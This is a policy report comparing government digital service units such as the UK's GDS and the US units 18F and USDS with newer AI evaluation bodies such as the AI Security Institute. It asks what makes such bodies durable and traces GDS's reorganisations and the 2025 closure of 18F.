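# Government Digital Service Units and the Durability of AI Oversight Bodies

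## What are digital service units, and why compare AI oversight bodies with them?

A digital service unit is a team of technologists inside government that builds or reforms public services across departments. The British government created the first one, the Government Digital Service (GDS), in 2011. The United States created two in 2014, 18F and the US Digital Service (USDS). Australia, Italy, Finland and Canada set up their own within a few years. Some of these units no longer exist, and others kept their name but changed what they do.

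Since 2023 governments have founded AI evaluation bodies, a newer kind of expert team that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which began as the US AI Safety Institute and had become CAISSI by November 2026. These bodies are too young to have much of a track record, but the digital units started out in a similar position and have a track record of fifteen years.

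### The problem the units were meant to solve

During the 1980s and 1990s many governments handed most or all of their computing work to private contractors. *Digital government units* (Clarke, 2019), a survey of six early units, reports that few people left in government could judge whether a contractor's offer was good or fairly priced, and few firms were large enough to bid for the biggest contracts, so governments signed long deals for poor systems at inflated prices. Because departments bought separately, a government might also pay several times for systems that did the same job, then find that it could not link them. Britain was an extreme case, with its government spending more than £16 billion a year on IT by 2009. In 2011 a parliamentary committee put "a Recipe for Rip Offs" in the title of its report on the subject.

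The most important American failure was HealthCare.gov, the website for buying insurance under President Obama's health reform. It cost about $500 million in contracting fees and failed on the day it launched in 2013. *Digital service teams in government* (Mergel, 2019), a study based on interviews with members of eight teams, attributes the failure to poor management oversight and too much reliance on 550 subcontractors. Officials without technical skills can check that a contractor has met the formal requirements, but they cannot tell whether the system works until it arrives, and by then they have spent the money. The White House hired a temporary team to repair HealthCare.gov and then made the arrangement permanent as USDS.

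### How a unit differs from an IT department

An ordinary government IT department, usually under a chief information officer, keeps existing systems running and buys new ones. Digital teams sit outside that structure, in what Mergel calls a "third space" between centralised and decentralised IT offices. They are close to the top of government, in a president's office, cabinet office or finance ministry, and have their own budgets. Their job is to redesign the services people use.

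Clarke, working mostly from public documents, reaches much the same definition and adds that the units share a doctrine. They release an early version of a service and improve it as people use it. They break large contracts into small ones so that more firms can bid. Where many departments need the same component, such as a login system, they try to build it once and let everyone reuse it. They also employ designers and product managers, who are common in technology firms but had not traditionally worked in the civil service. Mergel found that all but one of the teams had leaders from the private sector. The first head of GDS came from the *Guardian* newspaper, the first head of USDS had been an engineer at Google, and Italy hired a vice president of Amazon.

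These units varied widely in size and authority. By Clarke's figures, the Canadian Digital Service had 19 staff in 2017 and GDS had 653. GDS could approve or block other departments' technology spending, a power known as spending controls, and its instructions to departments used the word "must". 18F could only offer its help, and it told agencies that its web design standards were optional. It ran on cost recovery, charging the agencies it helped instead of receiving a direct appropriation.

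Mergel and Clarke disagree about Estonia. Mergel includes the Estonian chief information office among the eight teams, while Clarke treats Estonia as a country that did very well without a digital unit, and asks whether the working methods, rather than the units, produced the successes. Neither survey can settle that question, because Mergel relies on what the teams reported about themselves and all five of Clarke's interviewees worked at GDS. Both surveys are more reliable on what the units were and how they began than on how well they performed.

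### What AI evaluation bodies have in common with them

AI evaluation bodies work for governments. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says its mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. In one kind of test, novices attempt a potentially harmful task with a model's help, and researchers measure how much the help improved their chances of success. AISI says its results are not "government safety certificates", but they give officials some evidence for deciding whether to intervene. Unlike a regulator, AISI cannot approve or ban a model itself, as Eastern Eye points out. (The term "AI oversight body" covers both evaluation bodies and regulators that can require or forbid something.) To find a danger before the public encounters it, evaluators need access to a model before its release, called pre-deployment access, and most evaluation bodies get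 it only because developers agree. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI has no legal power to demand this access and that ten other countries have similar organisations. The American testing framework is also voluntary, and the government had still not published it as of September 2026, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

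AI oversight bodies, like digital units, start with a powerful patron and are set up quickly. Francis Maude, then minister for the Cabinet Office, was the patron of GDS, and Obama's White House was the patron of USDS. In Britain, a Foundation Model Taskforce began work in April 2023 and had become the AI Safety Institute by November, after Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, according to OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). A patron can find money and waive rules. Mergel also describes "political air cover", protection that lets a team take risks and make unpopular decisions. This protection may end when the politician leaves. Clarke reports that in the early days of GDS, officials feared the unit would not survive a lost election, or even a cabinet reshuffle that removed Maude.

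Both kinds of body also recruit from industry for short periods. USDS advertised "tours of duty". A 2024 job advertisement for the AI Safety Institute offered a post of 12 to 24 months at £85,000 to £115,000, with an allowance on top of ordinary civil service pay making up roughly half the salary.

Special hiring rules usually come with the special pay. Italy's digital commissioner told Mergel that the post carried powers to hire people outside the normal process. AISI had to ask the Civil Service Commission for an exemption. In *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the Commission explains that AI specialists expect to start work about a week after applying, which open competition for civil service jobs made difficult. A British statute allows the Commission to exempt appointments from open competition when the needs of the civil service justify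 it. The Commission used this power to let AISI fill certain types of role, on conditions that included technical and behavioural interviews.

But such exemptions, which bring experts in quickly, are meant for temporary needs, so the jobs they fill have an end date. The Civil Service Commission (2025) lists AISI's Head of Testing as a temporary appointment of 24 months. The Commission's *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* requires the Commission's approval for any fixed-term appointment by exception of more than two years.

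The legal basis was weak in both cases too. No statute created GDS, 18F, USDS or AISI.

AI evaluation bodies only partly resemble digital units. Digital units built services for departments and citizens, while evaluation bodies produce findings about private companies' products. An evaluation body therefore needs those companies' cooperation as well as protection within government. It also has no popular website to show a new minister who asks what its funding is for.

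### Who can undo a body

In this report, a body's legal basis is the statute, executive order, or decision by a minister or agency head under which it exists.

A statute is the hardest to undo, since only the legislature can repeal it. In the United States, repeal takes a vote of both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. A British government with a majority can usually get a repeal through Parliament, but it has to find the time and defend the change in public. But a hostile minister can still weaken a body without repealing its statute, by leaving its leadership vacant or cutting its budget.

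An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch. The president who issued it can change or revoke it without a vote in Congress, and the next president can do the same on the first day in office.

A decision by a minister or agency head is weaker still, because more people can reverse it: the person who made it, their successor, or someone above them. In Britain the prime minister can also move a unit from one department to another, which officials call a machinery of government change. Andy Burnham began one within days of taking office in July 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) presents it as a way to "rewire the state". Burnham merged the technology department with the business department and returned digital policy to the culture department, which left it unclear where GDS would sit, according to Civil Service World's *Burnham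 merges DBT with DSIT and gives 'digital' back to DCMS* (2026). The AI Security Institute (AISI) has moved to the Cabinet Office, according to the government's page for it, though the institute's own website still names the old technology department.

A government body's powers can require a different legal basis from the one that created it. A minister's decision was enough to set up AISI, but as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, a power to compel companies to share their models would require legislation. A body's mandate, meaning what others ask and empower it to do, can therefore be formally broad but still depend on powers that nobody has granted.

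These three instruments are not a reliable basis for predicting how long a body will last. A former director of Denmark's digital agency told Mergel that no law backed the country's digital signature. A former government CIO told Mergel that Estonia's "once-only" rule, under which citizens give the state a piece of information a single time, is only a principle, though Estonians tend to assume it is a law. Mergel hypothesizes from the interviews that more formal teams will find it easier to scale up their practices and make them routine, but the study did not test this.

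### What it means for a body to last

The units that lost their original form were absorbed, taken over or closed. An absorbed unit becomes part of a larger body. A unit that is taken over keeps its structure but gets a new purpose, as USDS did in January 2025, when President Trump turned it into the US DOGE Service. The government closed 18F in March 2025, as *Learning From the Legacy of 18F* (Eaves and Hartley, 2025) recounts.

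These labels describe the organisation, and the organisation is a poor measure of what has survived. Durability has four parts, which can come apart:

- Function: somebody still does the work that the body was founded to do.
- Powers: the body can still obtain, require or block the things it could before.
- Expertise: it still has people who can do the work well.
- Independence: it can still reach and report findings that its political masters or the companies it tests would prefer not to hear.

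Suppose a country sets up an Office for Model Testing with forty engineers and an agreement that developers will submit each new model a month before release. Three years later, a new minister takes over. The office keeps its name, building and budget line, but its staff now advise ministries on buying chatbots. The agreement with developers has lapsed, thirty of the forty engineers have left at the end of their contracts, and the minister's advisers edit every report before publication. A count of the world's AI evaluation bodies would still include this office, even though it has lost all four parts.

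Some of a unit's function can also outlive the unit. 18F is closed, but Eaves and Hartley note that several of its products, including the login service Login.gov, had already passed to its parent organisation for use across government. If Clarke is right to suspect that the methods matter more than the units, this may be a fairly common way for a unit's work to last.

An oversight body can become less independent without any change to its organisation chart, which makes the loss easy to miss. CAISI is formally a division of the Commerce Department, but in November 2026 ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported, citing two former officials, that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that this would mute its findings. Others thought being closer to the president might bring it more prominence and perhaps more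 money, so the same step could reduce a body's independence while strengthening it in other ways.

Expertise is even harder to judge from outside. Staff numbers and job titles give a rough idea, but much of an expert team's skill and judgement is tacit knowledge, which people use but have not written down and may be unable to. For example, an experienced evaluator may sense that a model could do better on a test than it just did, and know what to try next, without being able to explain to a colleague how they knew.

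## How did the UK Government Digital Service outlive its founders?

In 2015 the Government Digital Service (GDS) lost both the minister who had protected it and the technologist who had built it up. Eleven years later it still exists, with the same name and the same main website, after a split, a merger and two changes of department. But for about four of those years it did not have its strongest original power, spending controls.

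### Founding, 2010 to 2015

GDS began with a 2010 review of Directgov, then the government's main website for the public. Francis Maude, the minister for the Cabinet Office, asked the internet entrepreneur Martha Lane Fox to carry it out. Her report, *Directgov 2010 and Beyond* (Lane Fox, 2010), went well beyond that site. Central government had about 750 websites, many of them duplicating each other's work, and an online application for a student loan still ended with a 30-page document to print and sign. Lane Fox proposed moving everything to one site and letting companies and charities build their own tools on top of government services. A new central team in the Cabinet Office would control what the public saw, and its chief executive would have "the power to direct all government online spending".

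The argument was partly financial. Lane Fox estimated that moving 30% of the public's contacts with government services online would save more than £1.3 billion a year before costs, and that moving half would save £2.2 billion. The government was then cutting public spending, so it was a good time to promise savings.

In *Francis Maude's reply to Martha Lane Fox's letter* (2010), Maude said he was "minded to accept" the proposals in full after consulting colleagues, and he told officials to start recruiting an executive director. His immediate steps did not include the power over spending, but the government already had something close to it. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, reports in *Digital transformation in government* (2017) that the Cabinet Office froze new IT spending above £1 million in May 2010 and made the controls permanent in March 2011, the same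 month the government set up GDS.

The first team came together informally. According to the Government Digital Service's *A GDS Story 2010*, the civil servant in charge, Chris Chant, told a colleague to "get the people you need" before his own appointment was announced. Staff from several departments worked on the first plans after hours in a London pub. Mike Bracken took over as head in July 2011. GDS launched the single government website, GOV.UK, in October 2012 and had moved every department onto it by December 2014, which left them all dependent on a site that GDS ran.

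GDS then tried to do the same for individual services. It worked with departments to pick 25 large ones to redesign from end to end by March 2015. The National Audit Office reports that 15 were live by then and five more were in public trial. GDS compared costs with ten years of expected benefits for the 22 services that had data, and found the benefits larger in 12 and smaller in 10. In nearly two-thirds of the 25, the old systems behind the new web pages had not changed or become more efficient. So even with both founders in place, GDS found it much easier to improve the web pages citizens saw than the systems behind them.

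### How the spending controls worked

GDS could offer help to departments that wanted it. For the others it had spending controls. By March 2017, as the National Audit Office describes them, they worked roughly like this:

1. A department with a technology project checked its cost against a threshold. Any website, app or online transaction for the public needed approval, however little it cost. For other digital spending the threshold was £100,000, and for technology such as internal systems it was £5 million.
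2. The department sent GDS a request at each key stage of the project, showing how the plan met GDS's standards. GDS received about 500 requests a year.
3. A team of eight people at GDS reviewed them. The Treasury led on novel or contentious cases, and the minister for the Cabinet Office had the final word on technology spending above £5 million.
4. Services with more than 100,000 transactions a year also had to meet GDS's Digital Service Standard. GDS assessed them at three stages before accepting them onto GOV.UK as live services. It carried out 283 assessments between April 2014 and December 2016, and departments passed 66% of them.

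A department with a large new service therefore needed GDS's agreement at least twice, first to spend the money and later to open the service to the public.

GDS reported that the controls saved £1.3 billion in the five years to April 2016, more than four times its total budget of about £305 million for the same years. When the 2017 audit criticised GDS, a Cabinet Office spokesperson cited the savings figure, according to ITPro's *Spending watchdog questions GDS's digital transformation credentials*.

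There are good reasons to doubt the number. The government's internal auditors checked a sample of the claims for 2015-16 and offered only "moderate assurance", because the savings came from projections in business cases. If a department planned to spend £40 million and GDS persuaded it to plan for £30 million, the £10 million would count as a saving before anyone knew what the project cost. Some savings also happen only once. In 2013 the National Audit Office had judged that only 41% of the savings from the controls were likely to recur every year, though it accepted that the controls had helped departments make substantial cuts.

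The controls team also spent much of its time on small requests that saved little. Requests below £1 million took up 47% of its time and produced 1% of the savings claimed in 2015-16, while requests of £50 million or more took up 4% of its time and produced 67% of the savings. Departments often applied late, too. Of the projects submitted to GDS with a full business case in 2016-17, 40% had never been submitted before, and a project is hard to redesign at that stage.

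GDS changed the supplier market less than it had hoped. It used the controls to restrict technology contracts worth over £100 million, and it helped create G-Cloud, an online catalogue where small firms could sell to government. By November 2016, small and medium-sized firms had 64% of G-Cloud sales. But large firms still took 94% of the government's spending with digital and technology suppliers in 2015-16, less than one percentage point below their share three years earlier.

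### Without Maude and Bracken, 2015 to 2020

Maude left the Cabinet Office after the May 2015 general election, and Bracken left in September. Bracken's successor, Stephen Foreshew-Cain, stayed until July 2016, and Kevin Cunnington took over in August, so GDS had three heads in about a year.

GDS did not shrink, at least at first. In November 2015, two months after Bracken left, the government's spending review awarded it £455 million over four years. In 2017, the trade publication Computing ran the headline *GDS has continued expanding despite a recent exodus of leaders*. The figures below are from the National Audit Office, and those from 2016-17 onwards are budgets and forecasts.

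| Year | Budget (£ million) | Staff (full-time equivalent) |
|---|---|---|
| 2011-12 | 19.8 | 173 |
| 2012-13 | 36.9 | 228 |
| 2013-14 | 61.4 | 345 |
| 2014-15 | 90.8 | 493 |
| 2015-16 | 96.2 | 653 |
| 2016-17 | 150.3 | 911 |
| 2017-18 | 140.1 | 834 |
| 2018-19 | 87.1 | 800 |
| 2019-20 | 77.2 | 780 |

These figures slightly overstate GDS's growth. Of the £54 million budget increase in 2016-17, £43 million was reserved for certain shared products, and GDS expected to leave £45 million of that year's budget unspent, mainly because departments were slow to adopt the products. Many of the new staff were also temporary. Interim staff made up 41% of the workforce in early 2016, about double the usual share.

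The most troubled product was Verify, which let people prove their identity to any government service through a private company. In 2014 GDS expected more than 100 services to be using it by 2016. By February 2017 only 12 did, and nine of those also let people log in another way. Verify had 1.1 million accounts, against a target of 25 million by April 2020. The companies confirmed the identity of only about 70% of people who completed an application, when the target was 90%. Departments paid £1.20 for each confirmed identity, and many had trouble matching it to their own records. GDS had moved every department onto GOV.UK, but it could not do the same with Verify and had to soften its plan to make it mandatory.

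One explanation is that GDS had lost Maude, the minister who could insist that departments cooperate. Another is that Verify was a worse product than GOV.UK. The National Audit Office found plenty of evidence for the second explanation but did not investigate the first, so its findings cannot rule out that Maude's absence mattered.

The same uncertainty applies to the auditors' broader finding that GDS "found it difficult to redefine its role as it has grown". Several departments told the auditors that GDS's early, disruptive approach had helped. By 2016, though, departments had their own digital teams and programmes, and needed help with old systems, data and security. GDS had little capacity in any of these areas. It had one person to support departments on the security of digital services, and the post of chief data officer for the government, created in March 2015, was gone by August.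 These problems seem to have come more from taking on too much than from losing a patron, and some of them, such as the mixed results of the 25 services, date from before the founders left. The turnover did cause at least one delay. GDS had planned to review its priorities every quarter, but after the change of head in summer 2016 the next review slipped to October.

GDS also began to use its powers more gently, an approach it called "support, enable and assure". From April 2017, it planned to review each department's technology projects for the next 18 months as a group, and to have departments do more of the reviewing themselves.

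In *Dynamic capabilities in the public sector* (2021), Kattel and Takala trace GDS's strength to dynamic capabilities, which are routines for renewing an organisation's other routines. GDS ran communities of designers and engineers across departments, shared its software and reflections openly, wrote down design principles, and treated user research as its main evidence. If they are right, part of GDS's expertise could survive a change of head because many people shared it, including people GDS did not employ. But the study draws largely on interviews with insiders, who tend to remember such habits at their best. The auditors found that GDS's published advice on how to let computer systems exchange data was scattered across at least 11 blog posts as well as the official manual. They also found broken links and missing guidance elsewhere, which suggests that working in the open does not preserve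 much knowledge unless somebody maintains what the team has published.

### Division and reunion, 2021 to 2026

In 2021 the government split GDS. A new Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO) took over strategy and the spending controls, while GDS kept its name and went on building shared products. Both units were in the Cabinet Office, so the department kept the spending controls after GDS lost them.

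In its first week, in July 2024, the Labour government announced that it was moving GDS, CDDO and a small AI team called i.AI to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) (Trendall, 2025). The stated aim, quoted on the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's inquiry page, was to "unite efforts in the digital transformation of public services under one department". In January 2025 ministers merged GDS and CDDO and added i.AI and the Geospatial Commission. They kept the name GDS, although there had been talk of a new one, and gave it back the spending controls.

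GDS lost some authority when it moved to DSIT. The Cabinet Office administers standards and controls across government, and GDS could draw on that authority while it was there. DSIT was one department among many. When a journalist asked the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, whether GDS could still push reforms through, he replied, "yes, but we're doing it a different way". He was referring to a group of three senior ministers, one each from the Cabinet Office, the Treasury and DSIT. Such a group can be powerful while its members agree and stay in their jobs, but Liz Kendall replaced Kyle within a year.

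Leadership was also unsettled lower down. CDDO's head left in September 2024 for health reasons, and Joanna Davinson came out of retirement to fill in. In April 2025 she was still in charge of the merged GDS while the government looked for a permanent chief digital officer.

GDS's own size is hard to track after the move because the National Audit Office's *Department for Science, Innovation & Technology 2024-25* (2025) counts the department's core staff together. Their number rose from 2,576 to 2,974 that year, largely because of the transfers. The same overview cites a survey in which net satisfaction with digital government services fell from 79% to 68% over a decade, roughly the period since the founders left. It would be unfair to blame GDS for all of the fall, since departments run most of the services.

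The harshest criticism of the 2024 move came from the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026), published in June 2026. Trendall (2026), in *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*, quotes its main finding that the move's "operational delays", together with shifting priorities, had "hamstrung delivery" of the government's digital plans. The committee blamed both causes together, so its finding does not show how much damage the move did by itself. The timing of the government's detailed roadmap is consistent with the finding, though. In January 2025 ministers promised the roadmap for that summer, but it appeared in January 2026.

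GDS's products seem to have suffered less than its strategy. In its annual report, DSIT (2026) says that GDS put a GOV.UK app into public trial in July 2025 and issued its first digital credential, a veterans' card. One Login, the login system that followed Verify, had about twelve million accounts. This is the department's own account, but anyone with a phone can check that the products exist.

The committee also thought GDS should have stayed in the Cabinet Office, but it did not recommend a return because it considered another move unrealistic so late in the parliament. Seven weeks later the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, moved GDS anyway, but to a different department.

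### The abolition of DSIT

Burnham abolished DSIT in July 2026. A day after the first announcement, a Cabinet Office fact sheet placed GDS in the culture department, now called the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS).

The government gave two main reasons. It argued that technology and innovation are not a separate sector, so DSIT's functions would do more good inside the departments responsible for the economy, culture and public services. It also said the new DCMS would reflect "the inseparable nature of culture and technology". This is a reasonable case for putting online safety next to media policy, but a weaker one for GDS, most of whose work has little to do with culture. The government also gave the Cabinet Office the AI Security Institute and the lead on AI adoption across the civil service. DCMS is still supposed to modernise public services through GDS, so the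 two departments' jobs now overlap.

In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, written for the Institute for Government, a think tank, Dunlop argues against the break-up of DSIT. A machinery of government change has visible costs, such as new IT systems and bringing the pay of merged staff into line. Less visibly, staff get less work done while they are reorganising. Dunlop says the total cost could reach hundreds of millions of pounds. That figure is for restructuring departments in general, not an estimate for this break-up, and GDS would account for only part of any bill.

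Dunlop argues more convincingly that the break-up of DSIT was badly timed. The department had struggled for influence at first, and the arrival of GDS in 2024 had caused problems with senior recruitment. By 2026 DSIT had overcome most of these problems and was beginning to see the benefits, but the break-up means its teams must start again. Dunlop would have given DSIT more political backing instead.

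Dunlop and the committee both opposed what Burnham did, but they disagree about where GDS belongs. The committee preferred the Cabinet Office, because digital work affects every department. Dunlop points out that GDS struggled to transform government from there too. The record partly supports both. GDS had its greatest successes in the Cabinet Office while Maude was the minister, but it was also there when departments avoided Verify. Being at the centre probably helps, but it did not make up for Verify's weakness as a product.

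The practical disruption is easier to document. Two weeks after the announcement, the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, complained that the distribution of DSIT's teams "remains unconfirmed" by ministers, according to Civil Service World's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026). DCMS's *Senior Management Structure (Interim)* (2026), a chart from September, lists separate chief operating officer posts for the former DCMS and the former DSIT, and the DSIT post is vacant. In November the Government Digital Service website still sent journalists to the press office of the abolished department.

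GDS appears on the chart as two groups, one for products and one for digital transformation, each with its own director general. DSIT had already divided it this way. Christine Bellamy, who was GDS's interim chief executive before the 2025 merger, runs the products group, which provides some continuity at the top. The transformation group includes a team for "digital strategy and assurance", which suggests that GDS still checks departments' plans. Nobody outside government has much evidence yet on whether DCMS can make a larger department accept an unwelcome answer. Susannah Storey, the top official at DCMS, has also become head of the civil service's digital profession, according to Civil Service World's *DCMS perm sec Susannah Storey becomes head of digital and data profession* (2026).

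One Login has kept growing. By November 2026 it had more than 23 million users, according to the Government Digital Service (GDS), close to the 25 million that GDS had hoped Verify would reach by 2020.

The table shows what lasted through each phase.

| Phase | Name | Products | Standards | Powers | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding, 2011–15 | New | GOV.UK; 15 of 25 redesigned services live | Digital Service Standard in force from April 2014 | Approval of departments' technology spending | Bracken in charge from July 2011; 493 staff by 2014-15 |
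| After the founders, 2015–20 | Kept | GOV.UK kept; Verify far below target | Kept, but with poorly maintained guidance | Kept, with lighter reviews planned from 2017 | Three heads in about a year; many interim staff |
| Split, 2021–24 | Kept by the half that built products | Stayed with GDS | Survived, with duplicates that ministers later promised to clear up | Spending controls moved to CDDO | Divided between GDS and CDDO |
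| In DSIT, 2024–26 | Kept by choice at the merger | One Login grew; GOV.UK app in public trial | Consolidation planned | Spending controls returned, but without the Cabinet Office's standing | GDS and CDDO reunited; temporary leaders at first |
| In DCMS, since July 2026 | Kept | Kept | Assurance team still in GDS | Untested in the new department | Two directors general, one of them a former interim head of GDS |

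## Why was 18F closed and the US Digital Service taken over?

The United States created 18F in March 2014 and the US Digital Service (USDS) that August, for much the same purpose. Donald Trump's second administration took over USDS on its first day, 20 January 2025, and closed 18F on 1 March.

No statute protected either unit, so closing 18F and taking over USDS didn't need a vote in Congress. But both units had lacked that protection since 2014 and had still survived the changes of president in 2017 and 2021. Their weak legal basis explains how the administration could act so fast, but not why it wanted to. It seems to have wanted USDS as a White House base for cutting spending. It had no such use for 18F, which its officials called "non-critical" and its allies called left-wing.

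### How 18F paid its way

18F belonged to the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles technology, purchasing and property for the rest of the government. 18F grew out of the Presidential Innovation Fellows, a programme that placed private-sector technologists in agencies for six to twelve months. Many fellows wanted to stay, according to Eaves and Hartley, and Dan Tangherlini, then head of GSA, wanted a team like theirs. GSA first called the team Project X, then, confusingly, the US Digital Service, and finally 18F, after the agency's address at 1800 F Street.

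Tangherlini paid for the team from the Acquisition Services Fund, which Congress had created in 2006. Agencies pay into this fund when they buy goods and services through GSA, and it held $1.29 billion in early 2016. According to the GSA inspector general's *Evaluation of 18F* (2016), the fund gave GSA a reliable source of money that would keep the team running through changes of administration.

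Cost recovery worked like this:

1. The head of GSA's purchasing arm approved a business case, and the fund advanced the money for 18F's salaries and other costs.
2. An agency that wanted help signed an agreement with 18F on the work, the dates and the price.
3. 18F's staff logged their hours, and 18F charged for them at a rate that depended on seniority. In fiscal year 2016 the rates ran from $146 to $205 an hour, which was supposed to cover overheads such as training and leave as well.
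4. The agency paid, and the money went back into the fund. Over time these payments had to cover everything 18F spent.

Eaves and Hartley see advantages in this model. 18F had to convince its clients that it was worth paying for, and the advance gave it time to develop products. Because its staff worked for several agencies at once, they noticed recurring problems. They first published guides and reusable tools to address them, then built shared products. For example, complying with federal rules could push the cost of even a one-page government website to $3 million or more, so 18F built Federalist, a platform whose sites met the rules from the start.

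The drawback was that 18F had to keep selling its services to agencies. Some preferred contractors they knew, and 18F could not work where the need was greatest if the agency would not pay. In Moynihan's *Requiem for 18F*, a former employee describes another difficulty. 18F tried to train each client's team until the client no longer needed 18F. This spread skills around the government, but each success also removed a source of fees.

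Federal News Network's *After rocky history, GSA shuts down 18F office* reports that at 18F's tenth anniversary in March 2024, GSA counted 455 projects for 34 agencies, along with work for the White House, the Library of Congress and the House of Representatives. Client projects ranged from training workshops to whole websites, so the count is a poor measure of how much 18F achieved.

### What the inspector general found

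The inspector general began looking into 18F in December 2015, after several senior GSA officials raised concerns about its management. 18F had lost $31.66 million since its launch.

| Fiscal year | Spent ($ million) | Earned ($ million) | Loss ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 8.65 | 0 | 8.65 |
| 2015 | 31.76 | 22.26 | 9.50 |
| 2016, first three quarters | 41.33 | 27.82 | 13.52 |

GSA OIG gave three causes. 18F's managers forecast far too much revenue, including $84 million for 2016. They kept hiring anyway, growing from 33 staff in April 2014 to 201 two years later. Staff also spent 52% of their time on work that 18F could not bill, including 727 hours on branding and a chatbot that suggested alternatives when someone typed "guys".

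Unbillable hours were probably the smallest cause of 18F's 2016 shortfall. Its financial model assumed that staff would bill 50% to 53% of their time, and they billed 48%. Reaching 53% would have raised revenue by about a tenth, leaving most of the shortfall in place. Pricing may have mattered more, since one of GSA's aims in setting the rates was to keep them low enough not to discourage clients.

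GSA's leaders replied that new ventures in the fund often lost money at first, and that they did not expect some other ventures to break even within five years. The loss was only about 2.5% of the fund's balance. But 18F had already delayed its break-even date from 2019 to 2020, and its director of operations had written that some managers did not care about the losses.

18F was also careless about paperwork. It was supposed to start work only after both sides had signed an agreement. In half of its 202 agreements, the work period began before the signatures, and in 50 of them staff had already logged billable hours. GSA's lawyers had warned 18F about this at least 22 times. 18F said that an agreement took 35 to 65 days to complete and clients needed help sooner.

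A second report, GSA OIG (2017), found more serious problems with security. GSA had not approved 86% of the software 18F was using, and none of 18F's 18 information systems had held proper authorisation for the whole period under review. 18F had invented its own approval process, and it had signed technology contracts and agreements worth more than $24.8 million without the required review by GSA's chief information officer. The inspector general also blamed the chief information officer for failing to make 18F comply.

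In Nextgov's *Auditor Thrashes 18F for IT Security Vulnerabilities, 18F Staffers Shoot Back* (2017), an anonymous staff member replied that the auditors had found breaches of procedure but no vulnerabilities, and had not checked whether 18F's own process for vetting low-risk software worked well. This is a fair point, but at least two of the systems held personal information, and others have to place a lot of trust in a unit that approves its own security.

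In April 2017, three months into Trump's first term, GSA's acting head reported on a whistleblower's claim that the agency was unlawfully funding 18F's parent organisation, the Technology Transformation Service (TTS). Horne (2017) concluded that the funding model was legal, but that TTS's leaders had broken the law by failing to recover the organisation's costs and had committed "gross mismanagement". Horne suggested moving the fee-funded work back under GSA's purchasing arm, which had better controls, or paying for it from another fund that receives appropriations and does not require full cost recovery.

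A new Republican administration kept 18F in 2017 despite an official finding of gross mismanagement. GSA's *18F Corrective Action Plan* lists new procedures for reviewing internal projects and recording time. In 2023, the inspector general found that 18F had misled agencies about Login.gov, which had never met a federal standard for checking users' identities. Even so, Federal News Network judges that 18F had won back some of its clients' trust in the four years or so before it closed.

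### How USDS was different

USDS began inside the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. Eaves and Hartley compare it to the Marine Corps and 18F to the Peace Corps. USDS had White House backing, dealt with urgent failures and sometimes went into agencies that hadn't invited it. 18F went only where an agency had asked for it, and often joined projects before they failed. The two teams clashed at times, but Eaves and Hartley think the government benefited from having both.

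USDS gets money through the president's budget, which needs Congress's approval. The White House requested $45 million for it in 2025 and $35 million in 2026.

The two units employed people on similar terms. USDS staff typically signed up for two years and could stay for four at most. At 18F in 2016, 93% of staff had time-limited appointments, most of them for two years with an option of two more. In 2025 the Trump administration closed 18F and took over USDS, although it could have let either unit shrink by not replacing the people who left.

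### The closure of 18F

Most of what is known about 18F's last weeks comes from its former staff, who set out their side in 18F's *Appeal of Terminations and Request for Processing as Class Appeal* (2025). The administration appointed Stephen Ehikian as acting head of GSA on 22 January 2025 and put Thomas Shedd in charge of TTS two days later. Shedd had spent the previous eight years at Tesla, Elon Musk's car company. Musk was now leading the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting effort.

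Relations broke down quickly. Shedd told some 18F staff to meet individually with people from DOGE, most of whom would not give their full names. On 31 January the Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, published an article that called 18F defiantly left-wing and included staff names and pictures. Musk shared it the next day with the word "Deleted". On 10 February Shedd asked for full access to TTS's computer systems, and 18F staff objected that neither Shedd nor DOGE had a role that required it.

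GSA issued the layoff notices on 28 February, and Shedd emailed staff at about 1 a.m. the next day, so accounts give two dates for the closure. Nextgov/FCW's *GSA eliminates 18F* reports that Shedd called the unit "non-critical" and said the decision came with "explicit direction" from the top of the administration and of GSA. The email attributed the decision to Trump's order for large-scale layoffs and a GSA memo on cutting "non-essential consulting".

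Neither reason is very convincing. GSA had defined non-essential consulting as work that merely produces a report, research, coaching or an "artifact". 18F did coach agencies and write guides, but it also built working software. GSA was trying to halve its spending, but closing a unit that recovers its costs saves little. Former staff say 18F "mostly paid for itself" by 2025, when it charged $250 an hour and had tens of millions of dollars of work waiting. It plainly did not pay for itself in 2014 to 2016, but it had raised its rates since then.

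The timing also weakens the official explanation. Musk declared 18F deleted on 1 February, ten days before Trump signed the layoff order that Shedd later cited. This suggests that someone had decided to close 18F before the legal reason existed, though it does not show why.

The former staff believe the motive was retaliation. The 18F appeal argues that the administration punished them for their perceived politics, for speaking up for diversity programmes and for resisting DOGE's demands for access. In an open letter that Willison republished, they pointed out that 18F did the kind of work DOGE said it wanted, and that Shedd had called them "the gold standard" of civic technology. According to MeriTalk, 18F's director, Lindsay Young, wrote that the unit had become a target because it "proved that the government can be fixed".

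Sources differ slightly on how many people lost their jobs. A GSA employee told Federal News Network that about 85 people were laid off, while two of those affected told Nextgov/FCW that it was about 90. The appeal covers five named people and about 80 others, all with more than a year's service, so a few newer staff could account for the difference. Young's figure of "100 people" may include some who had already gone. GSA had reassigned sixteen people shortly before the layoffs and dismissed some newer employees earlier in the month.

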